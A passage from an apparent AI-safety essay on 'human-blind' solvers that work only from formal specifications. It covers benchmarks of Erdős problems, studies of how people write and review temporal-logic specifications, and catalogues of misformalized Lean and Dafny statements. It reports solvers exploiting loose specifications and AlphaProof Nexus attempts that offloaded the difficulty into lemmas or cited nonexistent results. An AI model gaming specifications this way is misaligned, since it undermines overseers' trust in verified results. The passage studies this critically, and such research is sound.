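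One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set of n numbers is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such fraction.

Other solvers soon overtook these results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page from the research group Epoch AI, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. OpenAI solved many of them at once with an internal model, whose results it released on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, but by October 10 nobody had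 confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The benchmark is good evidence that a theorem statement and a mechanical verdict are enough to set research-level tasks and grade the answers. It does not show that a human-blind solver could do the work, because all five models were general-purpose and Adamczewski and Bloom gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Even the list of tasks contains some information about people, since seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of both Erdős and Bloom.

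Bob's objection also still holds. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is often the harder part of research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover what a crucial lemma should state than to prove it.

### What these languages cannot express

The simplest limit is vocabulary. Adamczewski and Bloom could use a problem only if they could state it with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, or with short definitions of their own. Mathlib defines primes and graphs but not pumps or village clinics. An author can add definitions, but each one is another part of the task that must be correct. Gaps in Mathlib also make a task harder to solve, because the solver must first prove in Lean any missing standard theorem that the argument relies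 on.

The format of a task also restricts its answers. If someone proves that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often regard that proof as the definitive result on the original conjecture, but the benchmark gives no credit for it. Some conjectures might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, in which case the task has no acceptable answer.

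Open-ended questions cause a different problem because a correct answer may be uninformative. Comparator lets an operator leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. If the task is to supply a number greater than 37, the solver can answer 38. But if the operator asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false", the solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, on every answer of this type. Whether an answer is informative depends on what the reader already knows, and the proof checker doesn't have that information.

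Some goals have no agreed definition in any language. The list of uses for a proof oracle includes a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", but one commenter noted that somebody would first have to formalize those three words. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise postpone requirements such as not driving humanity extinct and start with easier ones. Under the list's proposed definition, an AI is aligned, meaning it has the right goals, if a simulation of all living humans would agree that it is, given unlimited time to study the world the AI created. This would defeat the purpose of a human-blind system, because the specification would contain an extremely detailed model of humans.

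A goal can also be perfectly clear and still be impossible to express in a particular language. Reinforcement learning often sets tasks through a reward, a number for each action in each situation. Suppose a delivery robot passes through two corridors and may keep to the left or the right, as long as it keeps to the same side in both. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards in the two corridors. The two acceptable policies should earn the same total, M:

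$$r_1(L) + r_2(L) = r_1(R) + r_2(R) = M$$

The two unacceptable policies change sides between the corridors. Adding their totals gives

$$[r_1(L) + r_2(R)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(L)] = 2M$$

so at least one of them earns M or more. No choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that this kind of failure affects several broad classes of task. The designer can avoid it here by giving the robot a memory of which side it used first and letting the reward depend on that memory, or by simply telling it to keep left.

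Ordinary temporal logic has a similar limit. It cannot express the requirement that an answer must not depend on who asked, which the operators of a human-blind solver might want to impose. A formula in this logic applies to one run of the system at a time. Suppose one solver answers 1 to both an American and a French engineer, and another answers 2 to both. Both solvers meet the requirement. A third solver, which answers 1 to the American and 2 to the French engineer, violates it. But each of the third solver's runs is also a run of one of the first two, so any formula that accepts those two must accept the third as well. Stronger temporal logics can compare runs, but checking a system against them generally takes more computation.

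## What formal specifications cost the people who write and read them

An engineer who sends the solver a formal specification gives it little information about people, but has to do work that the nurse's one-sentence request avoided. Somebody must learn the language, write the specification, and read it closely enough to approve it. Using a specification language also removes the chance to work out what one wants by talking about it, as people often do when they order a pump from another person.

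### Learning the language

Besides G and F, linear temporal logic (LTL), the ordinary temporal logic of the previous section, has two other main symbols, X for "in the next step" and U for "until". A student can memorise them in a few minutes, but learning to use them correctly takes much longer. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a research talk at which a roboticist introduced LTL and made a mistake that nobody noticed, even though some of the audience knew the logic. Two of the paper's researchers were in the room, and the incident led the team to test how well people understand LTL.

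Earlier research on Z, an older specification language, found a similar gap between knowing the symbols and understanding what follows from them. According to the summary in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about formulas with the habits of everyday language, particularly when the formulas referred to things in the real world. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience was the best predictor of accuracy. In a separate study, students in a specification course recognised Z's symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

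Most engineers never start writing formal specifications. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proofs, acknowledges that users often have to guide the verifier with annotations, which require logic most software developers have never encountered. Two surveys from 2020 support this. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 people who work on critical software and found that they considered formal methods useful but hard to use, with skills, education and scalability among the main obstacles. Hubert Garavel and colleagues surveyed 130 specialists, who most often blamed engineers' lack of training for the limited use of formal methods. Specialists may not be the best judges of why other people avoid their subject, and both surveys date from before language models could write proofs.

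### Writing a specification

Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL and short LTL formulas into English. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The students came from a university course in applied logic, and the researchers had all seen LTL before.

| Group | Wrong answers when reading LTL | Wrong answers when writing LTL |
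|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (57 in the course) | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |

The 2021 students had already had four lectures, a lab session and two assignments on a language that includes LTL. Their most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G, the symbol for "always". Without the G, the earlier pump formula, `G (handle_down → F water)`, applies only to the first moment. If the handle starts in the up position, a pump that never delivers water satisfies the shortened formula.

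Other mistakes came from the conventions of ordinary conversation. Some students assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula specified a change. That assumption is normal in conversation, but a formula allows anything it doesn't rule out. A few of the English sentences were ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it is off first and then turns on, and Greenman and colleagues treated some of the resulting responses as reasonable answers to a different question.

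These error rates are probably higher than those for everyday formulas, because the researchers chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. The students were also supposed to work without software that could have shown them what their formulas meant. But real specifications have many lines, and one wrong line can make the whole specification wrong. If an author gets each line right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an eight-line specification will be free of mistakes only about two times in three.

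### Cheaper proofs

For most of the history of formal methods, writing a specification took less work than proving that a program met it. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day for each line of C. The developers, Gerwin Klein and colleagues, reported in 2009 that the top-level specification had taken about four person-months. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. That fits Klein's figures only if it includes designing and prototyping the kernel, which took about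 two more person-years.

Proofs have since become much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction* because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so a language model can make mistakes and try again at little risk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

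It is less clear that stating what to prove also became easier. The project needed very little new specification because it proved much the same property everywhere. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes this property as a normal exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes and for a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

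The libraries also came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET. The programmers who wrote the tests had already decided which parts of each library to test and how to call them.

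Stating these properties therefore took almost no work, but they were also much weaker than seL4's specification. An image library that turned every photograph black could pass, as long as it never crashed. A closer match to seL4 is a proof, also reported by OpenNET, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard, RFC 1950. Here too, engineers had already made the hard decisions, when they settled the standard in 1996. Not breaking is about the only requirement the clinic's pump shares with every other machine, and the pump has neither a published standard that covers the clinic's needs nor a set of tests ready to convert.

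Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to decide whether the important property is that it never corrupts memory, that it returns items in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part of the program can't block the others. They also have to decide whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations other parts of the program can interrupt, and a faster prover wouldn't make any of these decisions for them.

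The difficulty also depends on what is being specified. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a few well-defined jobs, but no formula defines a good seat, only guidelines, customers' demands and taste. By this comparison, the pump's flow is like the engine and the shape of its handle is like the seat. The parts of a task that are easiest to specify tend to be the ones that have least to do with people, which makes human-blind design easier but doesn't help the villagers who will use the handle.

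Language models can now draft specifications too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how two Claude models wrote the theorem statements and key definitions for a cryptographic protocol, and then most of the proofs with little help. It adds that even experts often take ten times as long to formalize a proof as to write it by hand. A model that drafts specifications would have to stay separate from a human-blind solver, and people would still have to decide whether the draft is right. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) accept this division of labour in *PDD Kit*, a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research. People would spend more time planning and reviewing what the software should do, and proofs would replace much of the line-by-line reading of code.

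### Reading well enough to approve

That arrangement depends on whether people can tell a good specification from a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits, which engineers use for robots. Their participants were 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a series of positions from a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's moves. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into a red player.

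Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plan would meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it. After practising with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

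The participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped once they found a winning plan, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification unsafe.

When reviewers tend to approve specifications, their approval is less informative. Suppose that half of all draft specifications are faulty, and that a reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. An approved specification then has a 57% chance of being sound, compared with 50% before review. These figures are invented, but the real pattern was similar.

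Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some translated into indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in working out the consequences of a set of rules, which a reader has to do in any notation. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

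The two experiments seem to conflict because they tested different skills. The people in Greenman's study read LTL correctly about 80% of the time, but they only had to put one formula at a time into English, and all of them had studied the logic. Siu's participants had to predict what a whole specification would allow, which is the skill a person needs to approve one. An engineer could correctly read out every line of the pump specification and still not notice that it permits a pump with no spare parts. Expert reviewers can lack this skill too, as Lahiri shows with a specification they had rated as strong even though an empty list would satisfy it.

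Siu's result is only a rough guide to professional work. The game was new to everyone, only 13 participants knew formal methods well, and nobody faced consequences for approving an unsafe plan. Real specifications are also longer and presumably harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues do not use their figures to predict how engineers would perform. They criticize other researchers, who often promote formal specifications as easy to interpret. None of the 25 papers they found making this claim had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

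Siu and colleagues also propose ways to help reviewers. Reviewers could choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might reduce the bias towards approval. They could also be shown examples of what a specification permits, and be given specifications in equivalent forms that are easier to use. Different training might help too, since current courses include little practice in checking specifications by hand.

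### Judging examples instead of formulas

Software researchers have tried showing people examples in a system called TiCoder. A programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder then asks whether a particular test is correct, and discards every program that disagrees with the answer. It chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly, using the score

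$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

where G⁺ is the set of programs that pass test t and G⁻ is the set that fail it. An even split scores 1 and supplies the most information. A test that all the programs pass scores 0.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. Each did three tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and used a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to pick the correct program out of five. The correct program came from the benchmark that supplied the tasks, and a language model had written the other four.

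| What the participant did first | Correct evaluations | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and saw all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two proposed tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the correct output for two tests | 64% | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. One test shows why it can be easier to recognise a correct example than to produce one. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the smallest missing number, counting from 0, is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3.

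Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a wrong answer of 3 if the assistant had proposed it, much as Siu's participants approved bad specifications. In another task, however, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone who only had to accept or reject them rejected both. People can evidently catch a bad example when the error is easy to see. Misjudging a test removes every correct program from the list, so the researchers think users need a way to skip a question.

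The TiCoder experiment compared judging programs with the help of tests to reading them unaided. Nobody in it judged a formula, so it doesn't directly show that people judge examples more easily than formulas, although it is often taken as evidence of this. The assistants that used tests also removed one or two wrong programs, leaving participants fewer to check, which may explain some of the improvement. The study supports the narrower claim that a couple of well-chosen examples can greatly improve people's judgement of technical work they find hard to inspect. It is reasonable to expect the same for formulas, given how badly people did with them in the other experiments.

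In a larger test, a program that knew the right solution answered the questions in place of human users. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the first suggested program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four language models and two sets of programming problems. The simulated user never made a mistake, so the gain with real users would probably be smaller.

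The nurse could answer questions like these. At 0.15 litres a second, a 20-litre can takes a little over two minutes to fill, and at half that flow it takes about four and a half. Anyone who fetches water can answer the question "Is it all right if filling a can takes four and a half minutes?" A program can find that question with only a set of candidate designs and a simulator to show where they differ, and an engineer could write the wording once, as a template. None of this requires the solver to have a model of humans, although each answer that reached the solver would leak up to one bit.

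The method misses any flaw that all the candidates share, because a test scores 0 when every candidate gives the same result. If every candidate pump has too much lead in its valves, the nurse never hears about it. TiCoder's candidates came from a language model trained on human writing, so they tended to differ where people might read the request differently. A human-blind solver's candidates would differ for mechanical or economic reasons. They might vary in the thickness of a rod, which the clinic has no opinion on, and all share a feature the clinic would hate.

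### What conversation adds

A good engineer would have raised the subject of lead without waiting for the candidates to disagree. Engineers also ask questions that change what the customer wants. No design could meet the earlier pump specification with a 100-newton limit on the handle force, and a solver could report only that. An engineer talking to the nurse might ask how much water the clinic uses in a day, and learn that 1,500 litres is plenty. Half the specified flow of 0.15 litres a second would supply that in less than six hours. With the same 0.8 metres of hand travel, it would also reduce the force needed from about 139 newtons to 69, which is within the original limit. The nurse had never asked for the higher flow, and neither of them knew it was the obstacle until they talked.

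With a formal interface, the engineer and the nurse can still have this conversation for as long as they like before anyone writes a specification, but the solver can't take part. That matters most when the solver has information they lack, for example that a slightly wider pipe would halve the maintenance. A human expert would mention this unprompted, but a solver that only answers formal tasks can't. The engineer can recover some of this information by submitting the task several times with different limits and comparing the prices. This takes more work and more messages to the solver, and it only covers the quantities the engineer thinks of varying.

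### Who could still set tasks

If people could use the solver only through formal language, those best placed to use it would be people who already work with such languages, including mathematicians who write in Lean, engineers who verify software or computer chips, and some cryptographers. Many of their problems are already nearly in the right form, and they can check one another's specifications. Even so, more than a quarter of the LTL formulas that Greenman's researchers wrote were wrong.

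Everybody else would need an intermediary. The nurse would explain the problem to an engineer, who might in turn need a specialist in the language, and either could misunderstand what they were told. Most people already rely on specialised trades in this way. A builder's client rarely reads the structural calculations, but can walk through the house. The nearest equivalent for the nurse would be to judge examples of how the pump behaves and leave the formulas to the specialists.

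Intermediaries also cost money, which would affect which problems reach the solver. Suppose a good specification for village pumps takes 40 hours to write and check. For one clinic, that might cost more than the pump. Spread over a thousand clinics, it comes to 2.4 minutes each, so a manufacturer or an aid agency could reasonably pay for it and let each clinic fill in its own depth, flow and handle height. Chip makers and banks could afford a specification for a single use, but a clinic with an unusual well would have to pay for all 40 hours or make do with a pump designed for a different well.

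## When the task solved is not the task intended

If a thousand clinics use the same pump specification, any mistake in it affects them all. Suppose the specialist who wrote it never mentioned wear. The solver searches for the cheapest design that meets the specification and returns a pump with soft bearings. The pump meets every limit on its first day but seizes up within a month. The solver has made no error, and a simulator that tests the design against the specification will pass it.

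A specification gap is a difference between what a formal specification requires and what its author meant. When the specification is a mathematical statement, the gap is usually called misformalization.

A wrong proof is a separate and easier problem, because a proof checker rejects it. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that resolved nine Erdős problems, produced many such failed attempts. Chaudhuri reports that it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target, or relied on "known results" that did not exist. None of these attempts counted as proofs, because the system had to prove every lemma in Lean. A faulty checker, such as a version of Lean with a since-repaired bug, might accept a wrong proof, but that is also a separate problem.

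In a specification gap, the proof is correct and the checker works, but the statement proved is not the one the author meant. Running more checkers can't reveal the gap, because none of them has information about what the author meant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, is built around the difference between checking a proof and checking that it proves the right statement.

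A specification is too loose if it allows answers its author would reject, and too strict if it rules out answers its author would accept. The pump specification was too loose because it allowed soft bearings. If the specialist had instead demanded bronze bearings, it would have been too strict, because it would have ruled out designs using a good plastic that would have lasted as long.

### How formal statements go wrong

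The largest published count of such mistakes comes from a public library of mathematical statements in Lean. The library, which began at Google DeepMind, supplied most of the FrontierMath Erdős tasks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the library, reports 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts by where the error began. In a translation error, a person or program incorrectly formalized a text that was accurate and explicit. Other errors come from underspecified text, which is accurate but leaves something for the reader to fill in. In a source error, the text itself is not what its author intended.

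| Where the error began | Type of error | Corrected cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic: a Lean definition behaves in an unexpected way | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: for example, a condition is missing | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention: experts would know an unstated condition | 23 | 8% |
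| Source | Reporting: the problem changed as people copied it | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical: the original is itself mistaken | 1 | 0.3% |

About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation. This figure covers only the errors that somebody noticed, so it may understate the share that began in the original text. Anyone who reads Lean can find a missing condition by comparing the formal statement with the original, but finding a mistake in the original requires knowledge of the subject.

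A typical semantic error involved polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial satisfied the first version of the definition. Lean's natural numbers cause similar trouble because subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0.

One of the implicit conventions came from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. He asked whether, for any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N with at least N^0.49 members each, some number from the first plus some number from the second must be composite, meaning neither 1 nor prime. Green meant this for large N, as any number theorist would assume, but the Lean statement covered every N from 1 upwards. That statement is false for N = 1, because both sets are then {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

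Erdős problem 918 shows how a problem can change as people copy it. The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs a very large number of colours although its smaller subgraphs need far fewer. In one of the original papers, the smaller subgraphs need *at most* a certain infinite number of colours, and in another they need *exactly* that number. No graph can satisfy the second wording if subgraphs may leave out edges, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour.

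The single mathematical error was in problem 728. Erdős asked, roughly, for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are not too small and a + b exceeds n by a certain margin. His wording allows a one-line solution in which a and b both equal n, so that both products are n! × n!. The corrected problem also limits how far a + b may exceed n, which rules out this solution. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), it was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

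### Three problems of Erdős

Erdős problem 124 is about writing numbers as sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of some distinct powers of 3, some distinct powers of 4 and some distinct powers of 7. Erdős asked this for any set of bases d, all at least 3, in which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

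In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof that the answer is always yes. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement. The library's version contained an unintended condition, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so that mistake did no harm.

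Erdős himself had asked two versions of the question. In a 1996 paper with three co-authors, the powers start at some power of each base higher than 1, so in the simplest case the smallest numbers available are 3, 4 and 7. In two problem collections from 1997, the powers start at 1, which supplies three separate 1s for filling small gaps. Aristotle solved this second version, which was about as hard as a competition problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed that the Lean statement matched what Erdős had written in 1997. He added that Erdős might have miswritten the harder question, though he called this pure speculation. Erdős died in 1996, so he cannot clarify which version he meant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions separately.

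The statement of problem 978 was missing conditions. The problem concerns an irreducible polynomial f (one that does not factor into simpler polynomials) with whole-number coefficients and degree k. The question is whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any whole number above 1. For degree 4, this means values not divisible by any square above 1.

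Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* shows an early Lean version of this question. It covered every such polynomial of degree above 2, unless some prime p had a power p^(k−1) that divided every value of f. Two examples show that this version was false for uninteresting reasons:

- x³ + 2 has degree 3, so k − 2 is 1. The condition then rules out any divisor above 1, which leaves only the values 1 and −1. This polynomial takes the value 1 once, at x = −1, and never takes the value −1.
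- x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)(x+4) + 8 has degree 5, so the question is about cubes. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, and therefore of 8. Every value of the polynomial is then a multiple of 8, which is 2³. The Lean version did not exclude this polynomial, because its value at 0 is 8, which is not a multiple of 2⁴.

The written problem, as reproduced in Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #978*, had a related flaw. It excluded polynomials whose degree is a power of two, then asked about n⁴ + 2, whose degree is 4. The exclusion makes sense for an earlier part of the problem, about (k − 1)th powers, because p^(k−1) can divide every value of an irreducible polynomial of degree k > 2 only if p is 2 and k is a power of two. Excluding those degrees isn't enough for (k − 2)th powers, as the polynomial of degree 5 shows.

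The written statement of the problem also changed after several attempts to formalize it. It now requires that the degree k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime p have p^(k−2) dividing every value of the polynomial. *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdös, 1953), where the problem originated, states some of its conventions only in the opening lines. Anyone who copies a single question from such a paper can easily omit them.

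The answer to Problem 741, mentioned earlier, depends on the meaning of "density". The first part concerns a set A of whole numbers and A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can one always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

The natural density of a set is the limit that the share of whole numbers belonging to it approaches as the range counted grows. Some sets have no natural density because the share never approaches a limit. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between those levels. The set's upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, is 5/9, and its lower density, the lowest such level, is 1/9.

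The Lean statement used natural density, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* calls a literal interpretation. AlphaProof Nexus disproved that statement. Under natural density, a split fails even if one of the proportions merely has no limit, so a counterexample is easier to build. The problem's curators then changed "density" to "upper density", and the system proved that the answer is yes. The original Lean statement was not a mistranslation, since natural, upper and lower density are all standard readings of "density". The same thing happened with problem 125, where the intended meaning turned out to be lower density.

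### Contracts for programs

Software specifications have similar gaps, often in a single symbol. The specification from Lahiri that an empty list satisfies, mentioned earlier, is for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, and in simplified form it reads:

```
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> v in a && v in b
ensures no_repeats(common)
```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The specification accepts it and rejects [1, 2] and [2, 2], but it also accepts [2] or an empty list. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore be provably correct. To fix this, the author has to replace `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("if and only if"), so that the result must contain everything the lists share.

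The expert reviewers had missed the mistake, but an automatic test caught it by altering correct results and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The same test found other specifications that reviewers had mislabelled. But it relies on examples with known correct results, which people have to supply.

Verified systems in real use have had this problem too. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to files, networks and the operating system, where the proofs had relied on assumptions that real computers did not meet. They found no bugs in the proved protocols. Experts had built all three systems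 before AI was used to write specifications.

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to evaluate specifications that a language model writes. A program specification often has a precondition, which limits the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs. Nair and colleagues wrote several specifications for the simple task of returning any whole number y greater than a given whole number x.

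| Inputs covered | Condition on the output | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Only x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification gets perfect scores on its outputs but covers no inputs, so every program satisfies it. Nair and colleagues built this example deliberately and could not measure how often language models make the same mistake.

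They also collected specifications from two existing benchmarks, along with the developers' reference answers. One task was to compute the area of a triangle from its base and height. In the reference, a misplaced bracket makes the whole requirement apply only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference would accept an area of 999. The model's specification was correct, so it would have been marked wrong if compared with the reference.

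A second reference from that benchmark, for adding two numbers, seems worse. As Nair and colleagues print it, the reference requires that some number r exist such that, *if* the program returns r, then r equals x + y. Any r that the program does not return satisfies this, so the reference accepts every program. Nair and colleagues nevertheless read it as equivalent to ordinary addition. This mistake is very easy to make, even for people who study faulty specifications.

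### Why a good solver turns up the gaps

Mathematicians have usually tried to solve an open problem and failed, or at least seen no easy way to solve it. A mistake in formalizing the problem produces a different statement that nobody has tried, and there is no reason to expect it to be as hard. Often it is trivial, as with Green's sets at N = 1. A solver that works through a long list of formalized problems will therefore tend to settle the unfaithful statements first.

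Suppose that 5% of 1,000 formal statements are unfaithful, and that the solver settles half of those and 2% of the rest. It settles 25 of the 50 unfaithful statements and 19 of the 950 faithful ones. Of its 44 results, 25 answer a question that nobody meant to ask. That is 57%, although only one statement in twenty was wrong to begin with. In general, the misleading share of the results is

$$\frac{uq}{uq + (1-u)p}$$

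where u is the share of statements that are unfaithful, q is the solver's chance of settling an unfaithful statement, and p is its chance of settling a faithful one.

If 50 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful to the intended problems, a solver too weak to settle any of them produces no misleading results. As solvers improve, the number of misleading results rises, but their share of all results eventually falls. A solver that settled 90% of the unfaithful statements and 40% of the faithful ones would produce 45 misleading results out of 425, or about 11%. The share is highest when the intended problems are barely within the solver's reach, and people most want help with those problems.

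Improving the solver does not help in the same way in engineering design. A weak solver might copy the bearings of existing pumps because it can't find anything cheaper, so the missing requirement about wear would never matter. A stronger solver finds the cheaper, soft bearings because it is better at using whatever the constraints allow.

There is good evidence that this selection happens in mathematics. The library's maintainers regularly run automated provers to try to prove and disprove its statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine Erdős problems, but for two of them, 125 and 741, it had first settled a version with the wrong kind of density.

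An audit of 100 statements from the library that were not open problems, such as solved research problems and tests of definitions, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended. At that 3% rate, 1,000 statements would include 30 weakened ones. If the solver settled half of those and 2% of the rest, 15 of its 34 results would be misleading. If disproofs also earn credit, some of the unprovable statements may be easy to settle too.

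The best counterevidence comes from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes. Gemini, a general language model, selected 500 of its open conjectures and translated them into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 that remained after technical exclusions. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. This contrasts sharply with the calculation, which also involves 44 results by coincidence. Even if only 7% of such results were misleading, the chance that all 44 would be faithful is about 1 in 24.

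However, the original report is less clear. Chaudhuri describes the 44 as proofs of conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven. The reviewers may have checked 44 results and passed them all, or they may have checked more and kept only the 44 that passed. In the second case, the count contains no misformalizations by construction.

The conjectures also carried an unusually low risk of misformalization. Most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, so their Lean versions depend on few definitions that could be wrong. Adamczewski gave the same 492 statements to general language models, and the best of those tested on the full set resolved 147. Nobody reviewed those statements again, and he thinks at least some are probably misformalized and therefore easier to resolve. A second checking program also failed to confirm the accepted solutions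 to five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect. The OEIS result is a good reason to expect few gaps when the subject is elementary and somebody tests the definitions. It is much weaker evidence for problems that depend on words like "density", and even weaker evidence for problems about pumps.

### Remedies, and what a human-blind solver could do

A solver with no model of humans can't guess what an author meant. It can still help find gaps between the task as written and the task intended, because many of these gaps have consequences that it can work out without knowing the author's intentions.

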